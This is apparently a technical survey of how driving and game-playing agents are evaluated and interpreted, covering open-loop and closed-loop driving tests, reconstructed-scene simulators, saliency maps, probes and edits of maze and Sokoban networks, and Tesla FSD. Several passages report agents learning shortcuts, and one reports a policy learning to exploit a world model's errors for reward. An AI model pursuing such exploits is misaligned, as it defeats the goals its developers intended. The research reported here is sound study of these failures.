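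Brown and Young instead try to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. In their model, an object's score is the sum of the values for its colour and shape, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all features start at 0, and colour and shape values rise equally fast. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. A red plus sign then scores 2, so further training on it adds only 2 points, raising red to 3 and plus to 1. The agent now chooses a blue cross over a blue plus sign about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the plus sign.

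In the real agents, too, features of the first goal kept their value after training on a second, and a shared feature limited how much the agents came to value the new one. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave part of the old goal in place. The model, fitted only to agents trained on a single goal, also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, and the researchers tested only one network design, with one random seed for each training history.

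## Driving tests on recorded logs and in simulators

Open-loop tests average a policy's errors over thousands of frames, most of them easy, so a policy can score well on recordings and still crash on every trip. Suppose two policies both set the front wheels one degree wrong on every frame, but one alternates between left and right while the other always errs to the left. They get the same score. On a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 metres per second, the alternating errors nearly cancel out, but the steady error puts the car 2.9 metres off course after three seconds unless the policy corrects the drift. Testing on a recording can't show whether the policy would correct it.

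### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well open-loop scores predict driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of data, network depth, loss and other settings, while an automated expert controlled the speed. They compared each network's squared steering error on recordings with its success rate on 25 trips in a town and weather that were not in the training data.

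Among the half of the networks with the lowest steering error, the correlation between error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39²). The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments after random noise had pushed the expert off course. It reached 0.77 when the recordings came from three cameras, two of them pointing 30 degrees to the side. The side views resemble what a badly aligned car would see, so the test also measured whether the network would steer back.

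Changing the error measure also raised the correlation. With the ordinary single-camera recordings, it was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for a simple check of whether the network correctly chose left, straight or right. Adding up errors over successive frames, which should reveal a steady drift, did not improve the correlation, so drift can't be the whole explanation.

Two of the networks had similar errors on recordings, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large, brief error at a junction barely changes the average error, but it can make the car hit a wall.

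Developers often use the error on recordings to choose between networks. In 12 such comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error was the best driver only 6 times. Choosing instead by how often the steering was off by more than a tenth of the expert's angle identified the best driver 10 times. Codevilla and colleagues tried several measures on these same networks, so the advantage may be smaller on other networks.

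They also scored three existing networks on real dashboard video, but did not test them driving. The networks predicted the driver's action correctly 90.0% to 90.4% of the time on straight stretches, but only 32.4% to 50.7% of the time in turns. An average over mostly straight driving hides most of that difference. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls it unclear whether tests on recordings adequately reflect performance on the road.

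### Planning without seeing the road

Researchers tested many later planners on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in which the car goes straight 73.9% of the time. An earlier planner, AD-MLP, had scored very well on nuScenes using only the car's own motion, including its past path. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path because a human driver had produced it. Their planner, Ego-MLP, received only a navigation command and the car's speed, acceleration and heading. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that use cameras to detect objects and map features.

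The table gives averages for plans one, two and three seconds ahead. Path error is the distance from where the human driver went.

| Planner | Path error (m) | Hits a road user (%) | Hits the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD, blank images and own motion | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
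| Ego-MLP, own motion only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images, had the smallest path error. Blanking VAD's images reduced its object detection score to zero but added only nine centimetres to its path error. Halving the speed given to VAD raised the error from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. Li and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a safety risk, although any planner that uses measured speed would plan a shorter path when given a lower one. The blank-image test is better evidence that VAD made little use of its cameras, because a planner that relied on them should have failed without them.

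The usual nuScenes measures were also part of the problem, because they did not check whether planned paths hit the road edge. Ego-MLP did worse on this than both camera-based planners. UniAD has an optional final step that moves the planned path away from other road users. In one comparison, this step lowered the rate of collisions with them from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the rate of hitting the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

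Averaging results over mostly straight roads can make useful visual information look harmful. Li and colleagues built a camera-based planner without speed input, then also trained it to detect map features. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Because turns make up only about 13% of the test, the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

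### NoCrash

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder closed-loop test called NoCrash. The original CARLA test counted a trip as a success if the car reached its destination, even if it hit something on the way. In NoCrash, any collision above a set force ends the trip as a failure, and the car must arrive within a time limit. Each network drives 25 routes at each of three traffic levels: none, regular and dense.

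The training data came from an automated expert that had access to the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It drove for more than 400 hours in one CARLA town, in four kinds of weather. The researchers filtered this down to 100 hours, known as CARLA100. The expert drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed for visible pedestrians and never overtook. The researchers sometimes pushed its steering off course and kept its corrections, but not the pushes, for training.

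Their main network, CILRS, received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. These are its success rates after training on 10 of the 100 hours:

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 47% | 23% | 24% |

Heavy traffic lowered success far more than new weather did. Even on familiar streets, more than half of the trips in dense traffic failed. The effect of a new town is less clear, since the network did better there in new weather than in familiar weather. Codevilla and colleagues note that an earlier CARLA study had found a similar oddity but don't explain it.

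A trip counted as successful even if the network ran red lights. On empty roads in the new town and weather, the network completed 90% of trips but ran 64% of the red lights.

### The inertia problem and the limits of more data

The researchers also used NoCrash to measure how often trips failed because of the inertia problem, the form of causal misidentification in which a stopped car does not start moving again. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car stayed still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

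Among networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of trips lost to inertia grew with the amount of data. In the new town and weather, the network trained on 10 hours ran out of time on 4% of trips on empty roads, while the one trained on 100 hours ran out of time on 42%. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours lowered success there from 91% to 55% on empty roads, from 57% to 43% in regular traffic, and from 25% to 13% in dense traffic.

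In the training town, the extra 90 hours of recordings improved some results and did little harm to others. The success rate in regular traffic rose from 83% to 87%, and the share of red lights the network ran on empty roads fell from 47% to 27%. The extra recordings came from the same streets, so they taught the network more about that town without showing it another. Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that the networks reacted better to common vehicle models and colours than to rare ones.

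CILRS started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More data did not hurt networks that started from random weights instead. They reached their highest success rates with 100 hours of data, but still did worse than pretrained networks trained on less data.

### Predicting speed from the image

To reduce inertia, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's current speed from its image features alone, without the measured speed. This requires the features to capture visual cues such as free space ahead, a bend or a traffic light. The steering and pedal outputs use the same features, which makes them less dependent on the speed input.

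In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 14 points, but its table shows 24. In familiar conditions, success in dense traffic rose from 28% to 42%. Some cars still stopped and never moved again. The network also still received the speed as an input, so it could use the shortcut.

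Chance also affects such comparisons, so a researcher who trains each method only once could easily mistake a lucky random seed for an improvement. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times with different seeds and estimated the variation in success at 42% in dense traffic, or 38% with pretrained weights. On empty roads, pretraining reduced the variation from 23% to 4%. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one often ran into the back of other vehicles, while the other stopped when nothing was in its way and ran out of time.

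### NAVSIM and reconstructed scenes

NAVSIM's score, unlike path error, can be high even when the car doesn't follow the human's path. But the policy never receives the images that would result from following its four-second plan, so the test doesn't measure whether it would recover from a mistake.

Reconstructed-scene tests such as AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey build three-dimensional scenes from real recordings and draw what the cameras would see wherever the policy takes the car. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same planners on all three and on NAVSIM. Their own planner, also called Lao Siji, is adapted from comma.ai's openpilot.

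| Planner | NAVSIM (of 100) | AlpaSim (of 1) | HUGSIM (of 1) | Odyssey (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, which scores candidate paths | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA, which uses a world model | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage, trained further in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji, trained further in AlpaSim | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
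| openpilot as released | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

DrivoR led on NAVSIM but failed half of the AlpaSim scenes. This reversal occurred partly because two of the planners had trained in AlpaSim. On HUGSIM, where none of the planners had trained, WA-JEPA did as well as those two. The Odyssey comparison is less fair because py123d_garage received target points from the recorded route and Lao Siji had trained on some of the same drives. Gao and colleagues did not calculate a correlation between the tests because there were so few planners.

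These tests also need several measures. The released openpilot scored best at avoiding collisions on HUGSIM, largely because it often stalled, covering only 22% of its routes on average.

### Adapting openpilot for AlpaSim

Lao Siji came third in NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge, held in the AlpaSim simulator. The team started from the released openpilot, which can keep its lane and follow a car but cannot turn at junctions, so they added a route input. They left the image-processing part unchanged and trained about 5% of the weights.

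The main training method was DAgger. The policy drove through reconstructed scenes, and the expert, a program with access to the map, calculated a path back to the route from wherever the policy had strayed. Training also penalised paths that came too close to the road edge or other road users.

The team's own test had 433 scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from its route. Otherwise, it gets full marks if the car covers at least 80% of the distance the human driver covered. The released model scored 0.377. Further training on human recordings raised this to 0.766, and practice in AlpaSim raised it to 0.907. The team used these scenes to choose settings, so the challenge's private test is the better measure of performance on new scenes.

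An experiment during development repeated the 2018 finding. A version trained with a longer period of imitation on recordings had the smallest path error of the versions compared, but also the most collisions and departures from the road.

Hand-written rules still controlled much of the car's speed. The network supplied a path and an estimate of the vehicle ahead. A separate program set the target speed to the lowest of three limits: a general limit based partly on the network's plan, a limit for bends, and openpilot's limit for following the vehicle ahead. Removing the vehicle-following limit raised the number of scenes with a front collision from 15 to 76.

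Practice in AlpaSim cut the scenes in which the car left the road or its route from 56 to 16, but front collisions stayed at 15. The program that calculated the corrected paths never included slowing down in them, so the policy could not learn braking from them. Without the speed rules, Lao Siji scored 0.785, about the same as py123d_garage's 0.774. Lao Siji's third place is therefore good evidence about learned steering, but much weaker evidence that a network can learn from video when to brake.

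The other road users in AlpaSim repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. If the car stops at a junction and sets off later than the human did, a recorded vehicle can drive into it from behind. Traffic lights also don't affect the score. In 31 of 35 front collisions where the team knew the human's timing, Lao Siji was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. The team thinks its own rules for keeping up speed may have contributed.

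### What the demonstrations cover

CARLA100 grew without adding new streets. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, September 2026) described a way to plan what the demonstrations include. A program goes through every starting point on the map, finds the turns available at the next junction and lets CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It keeps the recording only if the car made a turn that the collection still needs. Each drive starts up to 25 centimetres from the lane's centre and up to three degrees from its direction.

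The released policy learned from 448 recordings totaling about 3.3 hours in two towns. It drove for hours without a collision, including on routes held out from training, and drove in a town that was not in the recordings. It sometimes left the road and returned, although the recordings contained no large recoveries.

These are Kieto's observations, made without a fixed set of routes or a count of completed trips or infractions. There was no traffic, so the results don't show how the policy would handle the situations in which CILRS struggled most. The policy also received laser measurements and a list of points along the lane, calculated from the map and the car's exact position, and the camera images included markers showing the route. The policy may have followed these aids, which are available in any CARLA town, instead of learning to recognize the road from the images.

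The study also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. An early policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving reportedly crashed in one run out of ten, but both the method and the amount of data changed afterwards. Kieto proposes comparing policies trained on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 3.3 hours of the new recordings. The car was driving straight in 89% of the training examples, even with the turns balanced by recording, because each 30-second drive includes the road before and after the junction.

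### Causal remedies

Several researchers have tried to make policies respond to the causes of an expert's actions. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) compressed the scene into 128 numbers and kept only the two whose past values helped predict the car's speed. They report over 75% less inertia and over 30% fewer collisions in CARLA than earlier methods. Their selection test finds true causes only if the 128 numbers include everything that influences the speed. The network also received a view from above, which made its task easier than driving from camera images.

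Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame noise in the demonstrations, such as a driver's habit of drifting within the lane. In training, they replace points on the expert's path with nearby points on the lane centreline detected by the network, and they penalise paths that would overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. Results from PilotNet support part of this idea, since training it on lane centres made it copy the recorded driver's position much less.

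In November 2025, their system completed 48.64% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, with a driving score of 78.08. This result is not necessarily the benchmark's record. DriveMoE, a vision-language-action driver from the same year, has the same success rate but a lower driving score of 74.22.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, address misleading context, such as a network that slows down at every junction because other cars often brake there. Their method groups the training scenes' features into typical contexts and then subtracts from each feature the part that the context predicts. They built it on a small version of VAD and tested both on three benchmarks:

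| Measure | Small VAD | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes path error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| nuScenes path error with the speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive success | 14.18% | 19.42% |

The improvement therefore extends beyond nuScenes, the dataset on which Tang and colleagues chose the number of contexts. But the gain in closed-loop driving was only about five percentage points, and CausalVAD still failed four routes in five. Setting the speed input to zero multiplied its path error by about nine, almost the same factor as for the small VAD, so the network still depended heavily on speed. Extra components can improve a network in other ways, so a better score doesn't show that a causal remedy worked for the intended reason.

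Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Tang and colleagues list AutoVLA at 80.54 on NAVSIM, while Gao and colleagues list it at 89.5. That gap is larger than CausalVAD's gain on the same test. The main evidence for Huang and colleagues' remedy comes from Bench2Drive alone, where CARLA's neatly defined lanes may suit a method that relies on centrelines.

### From simulator to road

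A low simulator score does not always mean poor driving on the road. The released openpilot did poorly in AlpaSim, yet drivers use it on real roads. The simulator test required turns at junctions, which openpilot was not built to make, and in a real car the driver can take over. Gao and colleagues also caution that if a planner never trained in AlpaSim, its score reflects the difference between AlpaSim's images and those it trained on, as well as its planning.

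A high score in a simulator does not guarantee good driving. PilotNet once improved in its simulator while getting worse on the road. Lao Siji's gains on HUGSIM suggest that it probably did not learn only the quirks of AlpaSim, but both simulators reconstruct scenes from recordings and may share flaws.

Rankings may carry over better than success rates, but Xiaomi reported matching rankings only for versions of its own model. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak link between error on recordings and driving performance to hold on real roads, but were unsure of the exact correlations. They called for a similar study with physical cars in varied traffic, which would have to run many different policies both on recordings and on the road.

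## What the networks represent about objects, motion and physics

Driving tests show where a car went but not what its network computed, so researchers also examine the network's activations, the numbers its units output. What they can conclude depends on the method. If a simple formula can recover the speed of the ball in Pong from the activations, then the activations contain that information. A network with random weights might also pass this test, because much of what is in the picture survives in the activations even if nothing uses it. To show that the policy uses the speed, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the paddle moves differently. To show that the network has learned something general about motion, they have to repeat the test at speeds outside the training range.

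### Saliency maps of the road

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, made such maps for PilotNet. Their program averages the grids of filter responses within each convolutional layer, enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the one before, and multiplies the two cell by cell. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input image. A pixel therefore stands out only if every layer responds strongly there. For example, a spot where the five layers' averages are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.36, but it would score 0.04 if the first were 0.1.

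The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the roadside. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, though as far as the researchers knew, the training data included no vehicles of that kind.

The maps of highlighted pixels are calculated without using the steering output, so they show where the network is active but not which pixels affect the steering. To test whether the highlighted pixels do, Bojarski and colleagues moved them sideways in 200 images and left the rest in place. The steering changed nearly as much as when they moved the whole image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

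This is good evidence that the steering depends on the highlighted regions, but the regions were large. The researchers added a 30-pixel margin around the highlighted pixels, which turns a line two pixels wide into a band 62 pixels wide. The test can't separate the effect of the line from that of the road surface beside it, or show whether the network treats a parked car as a car or just as the edge of the road. It could also miss cues such as the faint traces of image warping that later versions of PilotNet followed, since these can lie in the same pixels as the lane lines.

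### Blurring parts of an Atari screen

Another kind of saliency map measures the effect on the output directly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again and compared the scores it gave each move:

saliency = ½ Σ (original score − score after blurring)²

If blurring a patch changes the score for "up" from 2.0 to 1.0 and the score for "down" from 0.5 to 0.7, the patch's saliency is ½(1² + 0.2²), or 0.52. With patches centred five pixels apart on an 80-by-80 screen, a map takes 256 runs of the network. The researchers made separate maps for the critic, using its estimate of future reward.

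Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. As the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle but barely the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But the agent had a memory, and they blurred only the current frame. If earlier frames had shown where the ball was heading, blurring it in the current frame would barely affect even an agent that tracked the ball carefully.

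The researchers also tested their method on networks with a known shortcut. They trained networks to copy an expert agent and added pixels to the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely move. Control networks received random values in those pixels. Both groups played at human level or better, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed the first group responding strongly to the added pixels. When 31 students compared a Breakout agent from each group, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

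Saliency maps can also suggest why an agent plays badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors, which change appearance as the player eats the dots, but not to the ghosts. The researchers then noticed that the game doesn't deduct points when a ghost catches the player. Blüml and colleagues later found that agents trained with the maze hidden averaged between 4,549 and 7,188 points, compared with 3,174 for an agent that saw the full screen. This fits the idea that the maze is a distraction, but it doesn't confirm why the earlier agents failed, because the training method was different.

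### Checking the maps by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. They then tested three explanations of their own by making changes within rewritten versions of Atari games.

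The first was the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels in the wall of bricks. The saliency map strongly highlighted a tunnel in the original scene. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle, the tunnel kept its position relative to the ball, but the pattern of highlighting changed. The network's response therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel, but they didn't report whether the agent still aimed at the mirrored tunnel.

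In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Because the game has no randomness, an agent could use the score to track its progress along a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The agent did depend on the score, but the maps gave little indication of how much each change would reduce its reward.

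The third explanation was that the agent avoids enemies by responding more strongly to those nearby. The maps had seemed to show this, but measurements over 1,000 frames found no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to propose explanations and experiments to test them.

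### Object detectors in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked for units inside a CoinRun network that respond to particular objects. The network received a single 64-by-64 colour image at each step. The critic's output was roughly the probability that the agent would finish the level, because the only reward was for collecting the coin.

They used integrated gradients to calculate how much each activation contributed to this estimate. A simpler method multiplies the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the estimate changes with the activation, but this can mislead when the gradient changes. Suppose the estimate is a² and the activation a is 3. The gradient there is 6, so the simpler method gives 18, although raising a from 0 to 3 adds only 9 to the estimate. Integrated gradients multiplies the activation by the average gradient between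 0 and 3, which is 3, and gives the correct 9.

The researchers then looked for filters that contributed to the estimate in similar ways. In the third of the five convolutional layers, they found detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. These detectors also helped explain some of the network's mistakes. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin detector, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step. When the agent crouched against a mottled background, the network mistook it for a buzzsaw and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%.

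To check that the policy used these detectors, the researchers edited the network's weights so that one detector's signal no longer reached the next layer. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw signal removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
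| Left-moving enemy signal removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly impaired the expected skill, which is much stronger evidence than a highlighted patch on a map. But removing the buzzsaw signal caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network had other ways of detecting them.

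These detectors reveal little about motion, because the network received only one frame at a time. CoinRun draws its enemies with white trails, so the "moving left" detector probably responds to the trail or to the direction the enemy faces. The image also showed the agent's speed as two shaded squares in the corner.

The number of training levels seemed to affect which features the networks learned. Two researchers judged how many of the features made sense, for example by responding consistently to the same objects. On average, they judged that 20% of features made sense in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The first group completed about 63% of new levels and the second about 99%. With only 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorised how many steps remained and responded to irrelevant background objects. The judgements were subjective. For one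 of the 100-level networks, one researcher put the share at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues consider the link between varied training and understandable features far from proven.

Detecting coins is also different from pursuing them, because running to the right earns the same reward in normal levels.

### Redirecting the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network received 64-by-64 colour images, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area in the upper right corner.

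In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers accounted for path length through the maze. The agent therefore seemed drawn to cheese that was close in the image, even when the walls made the route to it long.

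About halfway through the maze-solving network, there are 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these grids had high values at the position of the cheese. This was true even in parts of the maze where the cheese had never been during training, probably because a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere. The agent's tendency to go to the cheese generalised less well, so the agent could pass up cheese that its network had located.

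The researchers then replaced the activations in these 11 grids with activations from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. The grids therefore affected behaviour mainly by encoding where the cheese was, although they also carried some other information.

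The network has 32,768 activations at this stage. When the researchers set a single activation in one grid to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went towards the matching place in the maze.

The researchers measured this control by the average probability per step that the agent followed the direct route to the chosen place. It was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over ten steps at these probabilities, the agent would have about a 1.3% chance of following the whole route with one grid edited and a 2.6% chance with all 11 edited. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it. The agent was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the upper right corner.

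In another experiment, researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and calculated the difference. Subtracting this difference from the activations during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The researchers could predict the effects of some edits, but they could not fully explain how the agent chose between the cheese and the corner.

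### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. DRC, a model-free agent for this game, has a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such an agent plans. The agent in this study learned from an 8-by-8 grid, with seven numbers describing each square, rather than from raw images. For each square, the researchers used a linear probe, trained to predict from a weighted sum of 32 activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the original grid, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves.

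The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network 15 more passes through its layers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found similar evidence with its own probes, including plans that improved with more computation.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases where the route was for walking and 80.6% where it was for pushing a box. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The activations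 therefore contained plans, and changing them altered the agent's behavior over many moves.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a DRC agent builds its plans. The agent received a colour image of a 10-by-10 board with one pixel per square, which is much simpler than ordinary game video. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels (grids of activations) stored planned paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel meant that the agent would push a box at that square to the right. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

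The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If a path runs into a wall, negative values stop it and can spread back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can replace them. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, including where each push moves a box and which squares block it. A network can learn such a model when it is rewarded only for good play and never trained to make predictions. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of weights in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

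Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 also let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, which has 16 times the area of its training boards. The same local rules can therefore work on a much larger board, but this was a single level, and the network needed the increased weights to keep long paths stable.

Sokoban is a favourable case for finding such rules because the network's grids match the squares of the board, each push moves a box one square, and nothing moves on its own. The agent therefore doesn't need to represent speed, friction or a ball that keeps moving between decisions. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

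### Cause and effect in models of traffic

Training a world model to predict what happens next might teach it how things move, but good predictions on familiar scenes don't show that it has learned the rules behind them. Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft model did poorly in a dimension of the game it had never seen.

Mistakes in a world model matter more when a policy trains inside it, because the policy learns to do whatever scores well there. Suppose the policy loses 100 points for a crash and, in the model, the car behind wrongly fails to stop one time in ten when the policy brakes for a yellow light. Braking then loses 10 points on average. If running the light loses only 5, the policy will learn to run it, even if the driver behind would always stop on a real road.

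Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, found this kind of mistake in models that simulate traffic. These models receive maps and the positions of road users instead of camera images. Researchers usually let a model control every vehicle and score how realistic the traffic is on measures such as speed, collisions and distance to other objects. Schofield and colleagues also ran each scene with the car whose policy would be trained forced to repeat its recorded drive. In one scene, that car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. When the model controlled both cars, the first went through the junction without slowing down, so the second did not need to brake.

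This is a test of cause and effect, because it sets one car's behaviour from outside and checks whether the others respond properly. The table gives the usual realism score for three models and the share of scenes in which forcing the car to follow its recording lowered the score by more than 0.05:

| Model | Usual realism score | Scenes that became clearly less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
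| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots but failed the new test about twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their training. GUMP and TrafficBots learned by controlling all the vehicles together, so a simulated driver could depend on the others behaving as the model predicted. SMART learned from recorded movements, so its training had already included cars it couldn't influence.

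The standard test also leaves out some of the vehicles a policy would most need to learn to deal with. Schofield and colleagues found that TrafficBots was 68% more sensitive to the change for road users that directly affected the chosen car's behaviour than for the vehicles in the standard test.

The researchers then retrained TrafficBots with each vehicle having a 10% chance of following its recording instead of the model's predictions. The share of scenes that became clearly less realistic fell from 16.7% to 7.2%. The usual realism score dropped slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655, so a developer who relied on that score alone would have rejected the model that was better for training a policy.

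## What deployed camera-based driving systems show

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras to see the road, and more than three million cars in the United States have it. These cars encounter low sun, dust and confusing junctions in ordinary driving, so their crash records include failures that a simulator might never produce. The records are much less useful for finding causes, because it is often unclear whether a crash was the fault of the camera, the network, a hand-written rule or the driver, who must supervise FSD at all times.

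### How much of FSD is end-to-end

Tesla's release notes for version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, describe a single neural network for city streets. Tesla trained it on millions of video clips, and it replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The company extended the design to motorways later that year. Its release notes don't specify which hand-written checks remained.

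Questions from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, suggest that FSD has other parts. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about "Vision Failsafe", software that detects when camera visibility is poor. NHTSA requests the software's training examples and the score at which it triggers, so Vision Failsafe appears to be a separate trained classifier. In an earlier letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks whether the car's perception of signals and lane markings conflicted with its map data.

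NHTSA's investigations cover every version of FSD, including those before version 12. The one fatal crash in its visibility investigation happened in November 2023, before most customers had version 12, so it is weak evidence about the newer network. Cars still ran different versions in September 2026, when those with Tesla's newer computer received version 14.3 and older ones received "v14.2 Lite", according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion*.

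### Glare, fog and dust

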